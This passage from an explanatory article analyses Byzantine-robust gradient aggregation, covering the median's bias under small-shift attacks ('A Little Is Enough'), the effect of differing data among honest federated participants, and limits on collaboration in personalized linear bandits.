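Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that such pushes can ruin training even when every false value lies within the normal spread of the honest ones. They trained a network on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a fifth of the machines hostile. Accuracy fell by 28 per cent with ordinary averaging, but by 45 to 66 per cent with defences, depending on which was used. The defences were a trimmed mean centred on the median; Krum, which selects the single report closest to its neighbours; and a combination of the two.

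They did not test the plain median, but small shifts can also cause its full bias, which is b(0.2)s = 0.32s in each coordinate when ε = 0.2 and there are many machines. If all the false values are one standard deviation too high, the average moves by only 0.2s. The median is therefore worse than the average against small shifts, although it is far better against large ones.

In another experiment, Baruch and colleagues shifted every parameter in all the reports by half a standard deviation, and the network's best accuracy fell from 59.6 to 28.4 per cent. By the bias bound, hostile machines could shift the plain median by the same amount if they made up about 28 per cent of the total.

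These results are consistent with the theorem of Yin and colleagues, which guarantees that the error stays below a certain level. In high dimensions, that level can be too high for a useful model. Near the end of training, the true gradient can be smaller than the bias in most coordinates, and hostile machines then largely determine the direction of each step.

### When honest participants differ

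So far, all honest participants have drawn their data from the same distribution. In federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, this is rarely true. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) lists the coordinate-wise median among the methods that "heavily rely" on participants having similar data, and says it is unclear whether these methods remain robust when the data differ.

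The median can fail here even if every hospital is honest. Suppose one coordinate of the gradient is −1 at 60 per cent of the hospitals and 2 at the rest. The average is 0.2 and the median is −1, so the median moves the parameter in the wrong direction. More data at each hospital would not help, because the true gradients of the two groups differ.

Differences between the machines' true gradients increase the median's bias even when they are symmetric. Let σ be the standard deviation of the gradient at a single data point, and suppose the true gradients follow a Gaussian with standard deviation τ around their common mean. With n data points per machine, each reported gradient has standard deviation √(τ² + σ²/n), which stays above τ however large n is. For n = 1,500 and τ = 0.1σ, the median's bias is four times as large as it would be if all machines had the same true gradient.

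*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) gives a bound that does not require similar data. The bound is κ₀√d times the spread of the honest reports, where κ₀ = 2(1 + ε/(1 − 2ε)). κ₀ is 2.25 at ε = 0.1 and 6 at ε = 0.4. It is still 2 when no machine is hostile, which allows for cases like the hospitals, where the median is wrong even without an attack.

Differences between honest participants also make attacks harder to detect. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that ordinary variation in each coordinate may then be close to a filter's threshold for rejecting a report. It describes a similar weakness in the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all reports. This estimator does not treat coordinates separately, but when honest reports form several clusters, it can produce a point that represents none of them well.

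Mitra and colleagues left the case of linear bandits whose agents have different θ to future work. *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits* (2025) solves this case when no agent is hostile. If the agents' vectors typically differ by τ, collaboration has its full benefit for about d/(Mτ²) rounds and none after about d/τ². With 100 agents, five dimensions and τ = 0.01, these limits are 500 and 50,000 rounds. After the second limit, an agent's own data are more useful to it than reports from agents with slightly different problems, even if every report is honest.
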